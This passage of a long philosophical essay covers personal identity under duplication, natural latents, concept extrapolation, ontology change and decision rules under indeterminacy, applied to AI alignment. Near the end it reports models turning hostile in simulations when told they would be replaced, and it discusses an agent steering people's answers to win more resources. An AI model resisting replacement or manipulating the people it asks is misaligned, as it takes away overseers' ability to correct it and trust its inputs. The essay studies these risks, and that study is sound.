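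The theorem is that Alice has her guarantee if and only if Λ is a natural latent. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ each reveal Λ, then Λ is information that they share. Bob's latent variables account for everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ share, so those variables must determine Λ. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice can be sure of working out Λ only if each of them reveals it by itself.

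The result still holds roughly when the conditions hold roughly. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another thousand flips. The two results nearly always agree. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch is uncertain about the first result by 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would be uncertain about that result by at most about 0.12 bits.

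The crystal structure of a diamond looks like a natural latent too. We can learn how the atoms are arranged from any chip of the stone, and once we know that, we can infer little about the small faults in one chip from those in a distant one. Even a very alien mind that studied the stone could probably work out its structure from its own latent variables. But cubic and hexagonal are two values of the same variable, so the theorem can help an agent find crystal structure in a new model but doesn't determine whether "diamond" covers one value or both.

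Wentworth and Lorell note that some parts of the world have no natural latent. We can apply their conditions to duplication, which they don't discuss. Let *X*₁ be what the wife sees of her husband on Monday and *X*₂ what she sees on Tuesday. In ordinary life, his face, character and memories are close to a natural latent, because she can learn them on either day and they explain most of what *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common.

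Suppose that after the trip she has one visitor on Monday and one on Tuesday, each equally likely to be Lefty or Righty. Every visit still reveals what the men share from before the trip. But suppose each man has a 50 percent chance of having developed a limp since the trip. If Monday's visitor limps, the chance that Tuesday's does too rises to 75 percent, because he may be the same man. The shared past therefore doesn't explain every connection between the visits, and mediation fails. Adding both men's present condition to the latent variable would restore mediation, but redundancy would then fail, because a single visit reveals the condition of only one man. The problem is slight in the first hour after the trip and grows as the men's lives diverge.

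The method works even less well for a variable that records which man is her husband. Whatever its value, both men say and do the same things, so no visit reveals it, and Bob can predict every visit perfectly without it. By the theorem, the wife has no guarantee that it corresponds to anything in his model. There could still be a fact about which man is her husband, since the theorem is about what other observers' models must contain, and a fact might leave no trace in what anyone observes. But the method can't carry that fact into a new model, only the past that the two men share.

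*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* points out that the theorem also assumes the two agents' latent variables are related only through the data, although other assumptions could replace this one. Researchers have worked out few examples in detail. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post by someone who had begun studying the subject, reports "big gaps" in the literature and too much hand-waving about how the mathematics applies to different kinds of concepts.

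### Extending a concept from easy cases

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the task of extending a concept beyond the cases in which an agent learned it. He proposes that the agent work out several extensions that all fit its training, notice where they differ, and then ask people or act cautiously. This directly addresses goal misgeneralization. In the coin game, such an agent would keep both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" as possible goals, and would notice the first level where they conflict. It might tell the wife that the man from Mars counts as her husband if memories matter, but not if the body does. That would be more useful to her than an answer of one half, but she would still have to decide for herself whether he is her husband.

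*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, avoids such conflicts by considering only questions with unambiguous answers. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief could put a photograph of the diamond in front of a camera, so the owner wants a second program, called a reporter, that reads the AI's internal workings and reports whether the diamond is really there. If a plan would take the diamond apart and rebuild it atom by atom, the reporter doesn't have to determine whether it is still the same diamond. Defenders of the restriction point out that the owner can choose a plan that leaves the diamond alone.

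Some alignment researchers doubt that a reporter could identify the point beyond which its answers become unreliable. They imagine a method that trains reporters on cases humans can judge correctly. It guarantees that a reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, and that it correctly answers yes in at least one case outside its training set. If designers could always add the new cases to the set and train another reporter, the reporters would eventually cover every case, including cases so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to judge them. The researchers think that people make such revisions according to their values. They ask where the information about those values could have come from, since the training set contained only answers to factual questions.

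They illustrate this with an operation that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Suppose a surgeon does this to Rex. Every organ would look normal, but he would starve because his body couldn't use ordinary food. Doing the same to the diamond in the vault would make no difference that its owner cared about. A program given only the geometry would have no basis for treating the two cases differently. It would also need information about what Ava and the diamond's owner each require, including Ava's need for Rex to be able to eat.

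The researchers have not proved that such a method is impossible. One critic replied that they had shifted from cases where the question had a clear answer to cases where its meaning was in doubt. If the doubtful cases are excluded, a good method might extend some way beyond its training and stop before reaching them. The researchers answered that to stop in the right place, the method would have to recognize when people would want to revise their concepts, which also depends on values.

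The argument seems strongest when the training set is very narrow. People's answers to factual questions can reveal a lot about what they value. If Ava calls a dog healthy when it can eat and play, and sick when it can't, a program could learn from this what she wants from Rex's health. But it would need cases in which healthy-looking dogs couldn't eat, and a set of easy cases might not include any. Similarly, a set of ordinary marriages wouldn't include one with two husbands.

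### Whether there is only one best map

A more optimistic view is that these worries come from considering concepts one at a time. A large language model has learned about diamond's crystal structure, how it bends light, what it costs, who wears it, and which isotopes of carbon it contains. One defender of this view argues that, with so many connections to match, one map between human concepts and any other ontology will fit best, and that it will let us translate between them. The defender's example is that Newtonian physics isn't hard to find inside relativistic physics, because it is what relativistic physics looks like for large, slow objects.

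This is a good answer to the worry that an agent might lose track of diamonds when it learns about quarks. But Newton's theory is a less favorable example than it seems, because at low speeds both of the quantities that "mass" partially referred to fit equally well. The defender also drafts a specification of diamond for training an AI, leaving blanks for how much carbon-14 to allow and how close an atom may be to a fault in the crystal. A crystallographer and a jeweler could help fill these in, which is a sensible way to write a specification, but somebody would have to choose the numbers because the map would not supply them.

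Language models may not share all our concepts even in ordinary cases. In May 2026, researchers comparing models' categories with people's reported that some models classed "words" as vehicles or clothing, and counted things that aren't weapons as weapons.

Duplication is a problem even for a model that has learned our concepts perfectly. Suppose that exchanging Lefty and Righty throughout the new model would leave all its predictions unchanged. Then for every map that matches the husband with Lefty, another matches him with Righty and fits equally well. So either there is no single best map, or the best map treats the two men alike. Learning more about the husband's life before the trip wouldn't help the wife, because anything she learned would be equally true of both men's pasts.

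Real copies would differ a little, if only because one machine stood on the left. A small difference might make one map fit better than the others, just as extra letters from Lefty changed the result of de Blanc's method. But the wife would have no reason to use such a difference to decide which man she had married.

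## Whether the answers are found, chosen or missing

Suppose the wife at the spaceport knows what the machines did to every atom, and everything the traveler and the man from Mars remember, want and fear. If "Is he my husband?" still has an answer, something besides these facts must determine it. Philosophers have suggested souls, real divisions in nature and people's own attitudes. Parfit thought that nothing determines an answer and that we can do without one.

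### Souls and organisms

Many religious traditions and some philosophers hold that a person is something beyond a body and a stream of thoughts, usually a soul. Parfit described this as belief in a "further fact". On this view, the wife could know everything about atoms and memories without knowing whether the person in front of her has her husband's soul.

The view fits how people think when they imagine being duplicated. It seems possible that the traveler wakes up as Lefty and also possible that he wakes up as Righty, and these seem to be different possibilities even though nothing else about the world would differ. In an online debate about teleporters, one participant wrote that he could imagine a universe where teleporters kill people and one where they don't, and wanted to know which one we live in. Another replied that it was hard to say how the two universes would differ, a question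 that someone who believes in souls can answer.

Parfit didn't think the belief was absurd, and he described evidence that would have supported it. A Japanese woman might claim to remember living as a Celtic hunter in the Bronze Age, and archaeologists might then find a bracelet exactly where she says the hunter buried it. If many such claims were confirmed, we would have some reason to think that something nonphysical carries memories from one life to another. He thought we had no good evidence of this kind.

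Even the bracelet wouldn't show that a single soul had lived both lives. Locke and Kant both considered whether one soul might pass its memories to another, as a billiard ball passes its motion to the ball it strikes. If this happened every night, the wife would have been married to thousands of men without noticing. A believer can reasonably say that one lasting soul explains an ordinary marriage more simply than nightly transfers do. But simplicity gives no reason to place the soul in Lefty rather than Righty.

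People who don't believe in souls can also expect to find an answer. Olson argues against uploading, in the editor Berčić's summary, that we are material beings and that nobody can move a material thing just by transferring information. If Olson is right, the traveler never left Earth, regardless of what his wife or the man from Mars feels. But this settles the wife's question only if "my husband" refers to a material thing rather than a chain of memories and character. Her past use of the phrase fits both.

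### A tie-breaker outside the mind

The philosopher Theodore Sider discussed this tie in 2001. He thought that our judgments about imaginary cases support both bodily and psychological continuity, and that inventing more cases was unlikely to help. But he also accepted Lewis's idea that a word's meaning doesn't depend only on how people use it. On this view, when several candidate meanings fit the use equally well, the word has the most natural one, which marks a real division in the world instead of an arbitrary grouping.

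Naturalness easily rules out arbitrary candidates, such as the rule that a child's mother is the tallest of the women involved. The women this rule picks out have little in common, which may be why nobody has ever used "mother" that way.

If psychological continuity were much more natural than bodily continuity, "the same person" would refer to it, even if half of all speakers had hunches that favored the body. Speakers would have to discover this by studying the world, because examining their own concept wouldn't reveal it. This is the limit Sider saw in conceptual analysis. If neither candidate is more natural, nothing settles which one the phrase refers to, and the question has no answer. Sider doubted that either was clearly more natural.

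His doubt seems reasonable. An organism is an obvious unit for a biologist because it keeps itself warm, repairs its own damage and eventually dies. A psychologist who wants to predict what someone will do next learns more from his memories and habits. Defenders of naturalness can insist that it doesn't depend on anyone's profession, and that the most natural division is the one closest to fundamental physics. But that standard doesn't favor either answer, because organisms are no more useful to physicists than memories are.

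### A miner and his backups

Conventionalists think that people's attitudes and practices partly determine who is the same person as whom. David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller defended a version of this view in 2020. They start with person-phases, which are short stretches of a life. In their view, whether a later phase is the same person as an earlier one depends on what the phases themselves want, such as to continue into a certain future or to have come from a certain past. They also think the relation comes in degrees, so a man might be half the same person as he was years ago.

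Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue that being the same person comes in degrees, using a story about a miner called Freddie. Every morning his company scans his mind and body, and if he dies in the mine, a machine will build a duplicate from the latest scan. Freddie takes risks fairly cheerfully, since he would lose less than a day. Then the company cuts its budget and scans him only twice a year, and he becomes more careful. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think the best explanation for his caution is that a duplicate from a six-month-old scan would be Freddie only to some degree.

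Critics replied in 2023 that the story assumes its conclusion. They argued that an old scan matches Freddie less well than a new one by definition, so his behavior adds nothing. They also complained that the story treats people like computer files. Freddie could keep a scan from his fortieth birthday and return to it whenever he reached eighty, so he would never have to die of old age. If the company didn't wait for deaths and copied every Freddie once a day, there would be 1,024 of them after ten days.

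Those results are less damaging than they seem, because anyone who asks what would happen if we could copy people should expect something strange. The charge of circularity is more serious. Freddie might also be cautious simply because he dreads losing six months of memories, as he would dread amnesia, without believing that he would become partly somebody else.

Conventionalism doesn't depend on Freddie, but it has another problem. Wishing doesn't seem to be a way of surviving, since a condemned man can't escape execution by coming to regard his brother's future as his own. A conventionalist can answer that attitudes only select among connections that really exist, and the brother has neither the condemned man's memories nor his body. The man from Mars does have real connections to the traveler, and on this view the traveler's attitudes help determine whether they are enough for survival.

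This implies that two men could use the same teleporter, one convinced that he would survive and the other that it would kill him, and both could be right. That is hard to believe about two individuals, but easier to believe about two societies, if everyone in one of them commutes by teleporter and their marriages and mortgages remain in force after each trip.

An answer that people choose can still matter a great deal. In a comment on Wei Dai's *Beware Selective Nihilism* (2012), one reader compared physical continuity to the right side of the road. The right side of the road isn't part of fundamental physics, but it isn't crazy for a driver to care about it.

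The Cold Takes blog post *What counts as death* shows how someone might settle such questions by asking what matters to him. Its writer used to stare at an object and wonder whether the version of him at that moment was the only one that had ever existed, which frightened him. Eventually he started answering "Yeah", and it stopped bothering him. When he considers teleportation now, he thinks about what he cares about rather than how quickly the atoms in his body are replaced. A conventionalist might say that he is helping to determine whether he would survive, while Parfit would probably say that he has stopped asking a question that has no answer.

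### One outcome, described twice

Parfit compared people to clubs. Suppose a club meets for several years and then stops. Later, some of its members form a club with the same name and the same rules. The old club may have had a rule that would settle whether they have revived it or started a new one exactly like it. Without such a rule, Parfit thought, the question has no answer, even if we know everything that happened.

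Parfit called such questions empty. The ring that fell into the sea before anyone tested it was either gold or brass, so there are two things that might be true of it. But "They revived the club" and "They started a new one" are two descriptions of the same event. Parfit thought the same of "He arrived on Mars" and "He died, and a replica arrived."

But the traveler's case doesn't seem like this to the traveler. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in reply to Dai. When he thinks about stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter, he expects either to see the next moment or to see nothing, as if he had died in a car crash. He admitted he was confused about this, but he didn't think his confusion turned a question of fact into one of values. Dai suggested thinking about other people instead. Yudkowsky answered that he cares about what other people see happen to themselves,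 so the same question arises for them.

Dai thought that what people see happen to themselves depends on how we define "people", much as whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound depends on how we define "sound". If people were basic parts of the world, there would be a single objective answer. We naturally expect one because people are basic in our everyday picture of the world.

This explains why the question would seem to have an answer even if it had none, but doesn't show that it has none. A better argument is that everyone agrees about which experiences will occur. A man will wake up on Mars, remember pressing the button and see the arrivals hall, and nobody will experience blackness. So "he will see the next moment" and "he will see nothing" don't differ over any of these experiences. Someone who believes in a further fact will say that this leaves out whose experience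 it is. That is true, but the wife already knew that they disagreed about that.

### Whether to move one's concern

If the question of whether we survive can be empty, it seems odd to base our deepest fears on the answer. Parfit therefore thought we should care instead about relation R, which is psychological continuity and connectedness.

The lecture notes *Never forget where you came from* distinguish two views. The Moderate View is that relation R justifies the special concern we have for our own futures, and the Extreme View is that nothing does. The notes add that we also share memories and feelings with other people. If R justifies concern for our distant old age, even though R has weakened by then, these links should justify some concern for others too, which blurs the line between oneself and everyone else. Parfit welcomed this. He wrote that he had once seemed to be moving through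 a glass tunnel toward darkness, and that when he changed his mind, the walls disappeared and he felt closer to other people.

Mark Johnston, writing in the 1990s, defended ordinary concern for ourselves and for the particular people we love. He argued that people don't need a theory of souls to have this concern, so refuting the theory doesn't undermine it. He treated division as a special case. A man about to become two might reasonably care about both of the resulting people as he would about himself, but Johnston thought this gave us no reason to change what we care about the rest of the time. On this view, even if the traveler's wife came to some unusual arrangement with Lefty and Righty, other wives would have no reason to stop loving one particular man.

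Johnston also objected to Parfit's argument that if personal identity just consists in certain other facts, then only those other facts can matter. He pointed out that by the same reasoning nothing would matter, because everything that happens to us presumably consists in the movements of particles, and no particle's movement matters in itself. Since that is absurd, a thing can matter even if its ingredients don't.

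Parfit replied that he hadn't been talking about ingredients. His example was a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. Two doctors may agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the patient is alive. If they disagree only about how to use the word "alive", what matters is the heartbeat and the lost consciousness, not whether the word applies. Pain is different, because how it relates to particles doesn't depend on how we use the word "pain".

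This answers Johnston in cases where the question really has become one about words, as it may have at the spaceport. It's less clear that it answers him about a wife whose husband has simply come home from work, since no one is tempted to call that question only a matter of words.

Philosophers still dispute both points. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, develops new arguments like Parfit's and applies them to population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be and how well off. Kris McDaniel has considered the possibility that persons are not fully real, and thinks that if so, we don't matter. Eklund (2022), in *Comments on Kris McDaniel's The Fragmentation of Being*, denies that this follows.

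### Giving up values one at a time

Dai made an argument similar to Johnston's about particles in an essay responding to Yudkowsky. In quantum mechanics, particles of the same kind have no individual identities, so there is no fact about whether an electron in someone's brain today is one that was there yesterday. Dai read Yudkowsky as concluding that it would be crazy to keep valuing physical continuity. But pain and happiness don't appear in fundamental physics either, so by the same reasoning we should stop caring about them too. Dai calls it selective nihilism when someone applies this reasoning to one value but not the others, perhaps without realizing it.

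He thinks people care about both kinds of continuity. A typical person would be reluctant to enter a machine that scans him destructively, and would also refuse to be gradually changed into someone with a very different mind. Dai recommends keeping every apparent value until we understand how to handle changes of ontology in general. If people wrongly talk themselves out of a value and live without it for long enough, they may never recover it.

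Another reader, Tyrrell McAllister, argued that pain isn't fundamental but may well consist of something physical, whereas some claims about physical continuity, such as "this is the same electron", correspond to nothing. Dai answered that this refutes only one account of physical continuity. People agree about which table is yesterday's table without tracking electrons, so another account might work, and Yudkowsky hadn't shown otherwise. I find this convincing, though Yudkowsky said he had never stopped valuing continuity and had tried to restate it in terms of patterns or causes.

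Another objection was that a hot iron hurts people whatever they believe about physics, but nobody would feel the atoms in their hand being gradually replaced. That's true, but the mother whose son has moved abroad wouldn't feel anything either if a company secretly took over his messages, and she still cares who sends them.

When Dai described the robot that collects spare change, he also suggested that there might be no acceptable way to restate human values in terms of physics. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want the translation to follow from a principle. But our everyday picture of the world evolved from whatever worked, and perhaps no principle connects it to physics well enough.

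One of his readers thought the problem was too many translations, rather than none. Many would meet the minimum requirement that the robot still collects change around the house. Only someone who insisted that the right translation be unique would be left with none. The two diagnoses are close, as the wife's case shows. She could restate her love in terms of the organism or the memories, but if she has no principled way to prefer one and can't accept an arbitrary choice, neither translation is acceptable to her.

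### Which values outlast the picture

The AI researcher Richard Ngo worries that few human values will fit into a much better understanding of the world. His main example is someone who disapproves of betting, then learns enough about decisions under uncertainty to see that every action is a kind of bet, including getting out of bed. She then finds it hard to keep disapproving. Ngo expects similar trouble with happiness, among other things. He thinks human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which themselves evolved as rough proxies for spreading genes. Rules of thumb tend to use messy concepts, which often don't hold up when people understand them better.

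The example about betting isn't very persuasive. One reader pointed out that buying groceries carries little risk for a moderate reward, while gambling carries high risk for a high reward. Calling both "bets" doesn't remove that difference, and the woman can still disapprove of gambling.

Another reader objected that changes of ontology never remove anything people really valued. We didn't stop valuing people when we learned that they consist of atoms. If something we value seems to disappear, either it still exists under another description, or we valued something that accompanied it and can now pursue that directly, or it was only ever a means to something else. Even if the thing doesn't exist, our values are unchanged, just as a boy who is disappointed that his mother had no time to bake the cake she promised still likes cake.

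The cake example falls short because the cake's value to the boy never depended on its being there, while a believer may think that other things are good only because God exists. A clearer case is a robot that values only pleasant experiences and then discovers that experiences are impossible in its universe. The objector accepted that the robot's universe is worthless by the robot's own standards. This is consistent, but it means that a value can survive a change of ontology intact and still leave its owner with nothing to want.

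The objector also suggested defining values as whatever survives such changes. That would make the claim true by definition, and we could never find that someone had lost a value, since anything lost wouldn't have been one.

A more interesting reply concerned believers who lose their faith. A truly committed believer can't imagine himself as an unbeliever, and wouldn't recognize the later unbeliever as his legitimate successor. The unbeliever may insist that he is the same man and nothing important has changed. According to this reply, the human being has survived but the agent who held the old values has not. The two sides therefore have to agree on whether the same agent survived before they can agree on whether the values did, and "the same agent" is at least as hard to apply here as "the same person".

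Some values include a way of dealing with surprises. *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay on what values are, gives the example of wanting a parliamentary government. Someone who wants this needn't favor any particular law, but she wants a parliament to decide whatever questions arise, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The value will last as long as the parliament can understand new developments well enough to keep control of them. A couple might value their marriage in a similar way, wanting to decide together how to handle whatever happens. This would work for most surprises, but not for the arrival of Lefty and Righty, because the couple would have to know who its members were before they could decide anything together.

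### Minds that people already copy

Nobody has copied a person, but engineers copy AI systems constantly. They can also pause a system for as long as they like or return it to an earlier state. *The Artificial Self*, a paper about identity in AI systems, describes several things a language model's "I" could refer to: the weights, which are the numbers that training produces, the character those weights portray, one running conversation, or a whole family of models. *The Pando Problem* adds that the same weights could support both Claude, Anthropic's polite assistant, and a sneaky character the essay calls Fraud. One character can also run on different sets of weights.

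These distinctions can affect how a system behaves. Researchers have provoked hostile behavior in simulations by telling a model that a newer model was about to replace its weights, as though this were death. For a model that identifies with its whole model family, replacement would be more like growing older. According to *The Artificial Self*, telling an AI to adopt a different boundary for its self can shift its behavior as much as giving it different goals.

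*Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that people shouldn't impose human ideas of selfhood on AI systems. The title refers to filling the reachable universe with minds built on a mistake. Models learn to predict how an AI character would behave, and they take cues from what people expect, so expecting an AI to be a separate individual who fears death can help to produce one. Kulveit worries that people will then build enormous numbers of minds that are needlessly anxious about being replaced and needlessly compete for resources. He suggests weakening our assumptions and inventing new words. He wrote the essay with Claude Opus 4, and warns readers not to treat the model's contributions as its preferences.

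One reader replied that a model trained on human writing has only human concepts to work with. The essay's picture of a mind that naturally has no self comes from Buddhism, which is also a human tradition. Claude claims in its contribution that AI systems can hold many viewpoints without conflict, but when a user asks for a second answer and gets the opposite opinion, the second has only replaced the first. Another reader expects the problem to change as AI systems acquire long-term memory. Systems that remember their decisions and act on them later will probably think of themselves as lasting individuals, because they will be much more like lasting individuals.

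Anthropic has taken a position between these views. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Fortune (2026) reported on in January, the company says it uses human words such as "wisdom" to describe Claude because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, and because some human-like qualities may be desirable. But in a passage quoted in *Conversations with Claude*, Anthropic also asks Claude to explore what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that its experiences must mirror a human's.

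Conventionalism seems more plausible for these systems than for people. Developers can influence which boundary a model adopts, and it's hard to see what else would make one boundary correct. But the experiments show only that a model acts differently when someone tells it that it is its weights. Whether this makes the model its weights is as disputable as whether the cheerful commuter survives his trip.

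Long-term memory would also make copying harder to ignore. If a family had talked to the same AI system every day for ten years and an engineer then copied it in an afternoon, both copies would remember the children growing up. The family might want to know which one was theirs.

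## Acting on a value when it is undetermined whether its object is present

If the family can afford to run only one of the two AI systems, they will have to choose which one to switch off, even if there is no fact about which one was theirs.

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, J. Robert G. Williams (2014; not Bernard Williams, who wrote about the torturer) asks what people should do when it is indeterminate whether something they care about is present. His example uses the Cabinet, a machine from a thought experiment by Peter van Inwagen. Someone goes in and someone comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Just before Alpha steps in, a broker offers to give thousands of dollars to whoever comes out if Alpha pays $100 now. Alpha cares only about himself, so he would pay if he were sure he would survive, and would spend the money on a last party if he were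 sure he wouldn't.

### Two clinics

Suppose Nora has five years to live and wants only to live as long as possible. A clinic offers to upload her mind, which would destroy her brain. The upload would be conscious and run for 40 years.

At one clinic, the machine works half the time. When it works, everyone agrees that the patient survives, and when it fails, the patient never wakes up. Nora can multiply 40 years by one half to get 20, and compare that with the five she would have without the procedure. She could also look for evidence by having an engineer inspect the machine or by checking how many earlier patients survived, which should be about 500 out of a thousand.

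At a second clinic, the machine always works perfectly, but one sharpening of "the same person" counts the result as Nora's survival and another counts it as her death. Inspecting the machine won't help, and neither will looking at a thousand earlier patients, because all of them survived on one sharpening and none did on the other. It is therefore unclear what Nora would be assigning a probability of one half to. An epistemicist would say that there is a hidden fact that Nora doesn't know, so she can use probabilities at both clinics. Anyone who thinks there is no such fact needs another way to choose.

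| Nora's choice | Years she lives if the upload is Nora | Years she lives if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | 40 | 0 |
| Decline | 5 | 5 |

### Three rules

The most permissive rule allows any choice that is best on at least one sharpening. Williams calls it Caprice, a name he takes from Brian Weatherson. Under this rule, Nora may upload or decline. Its main fault is that it doesn't help her decide. Williams adds that she should choose at random, with the probability of each option matching the share of sharpenings that favor it.

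Williams reaches this odd advice by elimination. Alpha would be treating indeterminate survival as death if he refused every offer from the broker, however large the prize, and as ordinary survival if he accepted every offer. He could instead accept only when the prize was large enough, but Williams thinks this makes sense only for epistemicists and for people who believe that truth comes in degrees. Everyone else should expect Alpha to accept some offers and refuse others, even when the offers are identical.

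People who do believe in degrees can take a weighted average over the sharpenings. If Nora gives survival a weight of *w*, uploading is worth 40*w* years to her and declining is worth 5, so she should upload if *w* is more than 1/8. In *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (2014), Williams explains how such weights might arise. Parfit thought we should care about a later person in proportion to how strongly our psychology connects us to him. Lewis held that nothing settles how strong the connection must be for two stages of a life to belong to one person, and he argued that a connection's strength matches the share of acceptable thresholds it passes. If Alpha's connection to the man who comes out has strength 0.7, he should value that man's gains at 70 percent of his own.

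This works well when a connection fades gradually, as in Parfit's series of operations that ends with Greta Garbo. But Nora's connection to her upload is as strong as her connection to herself tomorrow. The sharpenings differ on whether that kind of connection is enough, so we can't use its strength to weight them. We could instead give each sharpening equal weight. If one sharpening is psychological and seven require the same body, organism or brain in slightly different senses, survival gets a weight of 1/8 and Nora has no reason to prefer either choice. If a philosopher then distinguishes an eighth bodily sense, uploading is worth only about 4.4 years and she should decline, although nothing about the machine or Nora has changed.

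A cautious chooser could compare the worst outcomes. The worst result of uploading is no more life, and the worst result of declining is five more years, so Nora should decline. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule roughly like this for choosing among the options that Caprice permits. The main fault of comparing only worst outcomes is that it ignores how much Nora could gain. She would have to decline even if the upload would run for 4,000 years and she had only a day left to live.

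Suppose the clinic also offers to wait four years before uploading Nora. By then, her illness will have damaged her brain, so the upload will run for only 30 years. If she waits, she gets 34 years if the upload is her and four if it isn't. With a weight of 1/4 on survival, waiting is worth 11.5 years, uploading now is worth 10 and declining is worth 5, so the averaging rule favors waiting. Caprice forbids it, because uploading now is better on the sharpening where the upload is her, and declining is better on the one where it isn't.

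Williams accepts this consequence. He imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death. An expensive treatment would be best if the patient is alive, and no treatment would be best if he is dead. A cheap, mediocre treatment could be a sensible hedge if the doctors didn't know whether he was alive, but Williams thinks that when this is indeterminate, they have to choose between the expensive treatment and none. This is hard to accept, since most people in Nora's position would probably find the four-year wait attractive. Williams could reply that hedging makes sense when we might turn out to be wrong, which Nora never will.

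The account of sharpenings doesn't settle which rule to use. Williams points out that people who agree that a claim is true on some sharpenings and false on others can still reject the claim, accept it, believe it to some degree, or hold that no single attitude to it is determinately correct. In an earlier paper, he argued that different cases of indeterminacy may call for different attitudes. One critic replied that this view either makes "indeterminacy" a name for several unrelated things or goes further than his arguments justify. In *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), Williams later compared three broad kinds of advice for people facing a moral choice with no determinate right answer, and wrote that it was too early to tell which would be vindicated.

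### Changing one's mind at a loss

Caprice also causes trouble when Nora has to choose more than once. Suppose she pays $10,000 to reserve a place at the clinic, which makes sense on the sharpening where the upload is her. A week later, the clinic offers her $5,000 to give up the place, and she accepts, which makes sense on the other sharpening. She now has five years to live and $5,000 less than if she had refused at the start. She is worse off on both sharpenings, though Caprice permitted each step. If she made each choice by flipping a fair coin, she would lose money this way a quarter of the time.

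Williams proposes that Nora keep a record. Whenever she acts, she crosses off the sharpenings on which the act was a mistake, and she uses only the remaining ones for later choices. So once she has paid for her place, she has to keep it. Williams is inclined to think that Nora thereby comes to believe she will survive, rather than staying undecided and merely keeping track of her choices, though he admits that this belief is arbitrary. Adam Elga had objected to a similar rule for ordinary uncertainty because it changes people's beliefs without giving them evidence. That seems a serious problem here, because a random choice on Monday could leave Nora convinced by Friday that she will live for another forty years.

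Elga also raised a puzzle about waiting. Suppose the clinic offers Nora $100 to put off her decision for five minutes. She should obviously take the money, since she can still choose either option afterwards. But suppose she knows that she will then choose at random between uploading and declining. On one sharpening, waiting gives her an average of 22.5 years, while uploading now would give her 40. On the other, waiting gives her an average of 2.5 years, while declining now would give her five. So waiting is not the best option on either sharpening.

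Williams answers that when Nora works out what is best on a sharpening, she should assume that she will still be following it five minutes later. She then loses nothing by waiting. But this assumption doesn't help if the clinic offers her $100 to let a coin decide. She has to refuse, even though the coin would give her the same chances as her own random choice. Williams considers this a distinctive prediction of his theory and knows of no argument that it is wrong.

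### When the doubtful kind is cheaper

Nora's choice affects one life, but a powerful agent with a goal like "make diamond" could make the same sort of choice about everything it controls.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 units of resources. A carat of ordinary cubic diamond takes ten units to obtain, and a carat of lonsdaleite, the hexagonal form, takes one. (These figures are invented.) On one sharpening of "diamond", lonsdaleite counts in full, and on another it doesn't count at all.

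| What the agent makes | Carats of diamond if lonsdaleite counts | Carats if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Only cubic diamond | 100 | 100 |
| Half its resources on each | 550 | 50 |
| Only lonsdaleite | 1,000 | 0 |

If the agent assumes that lonsdaleite counts as diamond, it will make only lonsdaleite. Averaging hardly helps, because the agent still makes only lonsdaleite if it gives any weight above 1/10 to the sharpening that includes it. Caprice permits the agent to make only lonsdaleite or only cubic diamond, but not to split its resources evenly between them. Only the worst-case rule leads the agent to make cubic diamond.

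The averaging rule does worse when the agent searches more widely. Suppose it finds a material with a weight of only 2 percent that costs a thousandth as much as cubic diamond. It could make 100,000 carats, worth 2,000 after weighting, instead of cubic diamond worth 100. The agent would then make something hardly anyone would call diamond, because it was so cheap. Designers could reduce the problem by making each extra carat worth less to the agent than the one before, which would give it a reason to make some of each material.

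The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose an agent wants as many people as possible to have good lives, and can support either 1,000 people with bodies or 10,000 uploads. The easiest way to fill the computers is to make one contented upload and copy it. Even if everyone agrees that the copies are conscious, it may be indeterminate whether 10,000 exact copies living through the same pleasant day are 10,000 people or one. If the agent gives both answers equal weight, it will value the copies as about 5,000 people and prefer them to 1,000 different people. This is much worse than making the wrong crystals if the 1,000 people are already alive and depend on those resources.

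### Staying with clear cases

Designers could tell the agent to make only what counts as diamond on every sharpening. It would then make 100 carats of cubic diamond and give up the chance of making 1,000. Most people would probably accept that trade-off for diamonds.

But the boundary of the clear cases is unclear, and an agent that looks for the clear diamond that takes the fewest resources to make will tend to end up near that boundary. The instruction also covers only what the agent makes. If 10,000 copies already exist and need electricity, supplying it and cutting it off each treat the copies in a definite way, so the agent can't choose a clear case instead. Nora can at least decline, but the wife at the spaceport has to either take Lefty home or leave him there.

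### Asking people, and counting them

An agent could also ask people what they want. This seems right when the answer has to be chosen, because people then choose it for themselves. But an agent that gets ten times as much "diamond" if people count lonsdaleite has a strong reason to influence their answer, and it might not have to lie to do so. In one of the surveys about copying, people were much more likely to identify with the copy after reading a description of waking up as it, so an agent that chose the wording could strongly influence the answer. Arbital lists this among the things designers would have to rule out, by showing that the agent has no motive to steer people toward one answer.

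Copying can also make it unclear whom the agent should ask. Arbital suggests that an agent might identify its programmers as the people who caused its code to exist. If one of them later goes through a teleporter with two receivers, the two people who step out trace back equally well to the person who wrote the code. Designers could avoid the question by telling the agent to take instructions from whoever appears on a particular webcam, but then it couldn't switch to a new webcam, and anyone who sat down in front of the original could give it orders.

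Putting the question to a vote doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a town of 100 people is about to vote on whether copies of people should have their own votes. Forty are in favor and 60 are against. The day before the vote, one supporter makes 1,000 copies of himself. If each copy gets a vote, the proposal passes by 1,040 to 60. If the copies have to share his vote, it fails by 40 to 60. Each method of counting produces a majority for itself, so the town can't use the vote to choose between them.

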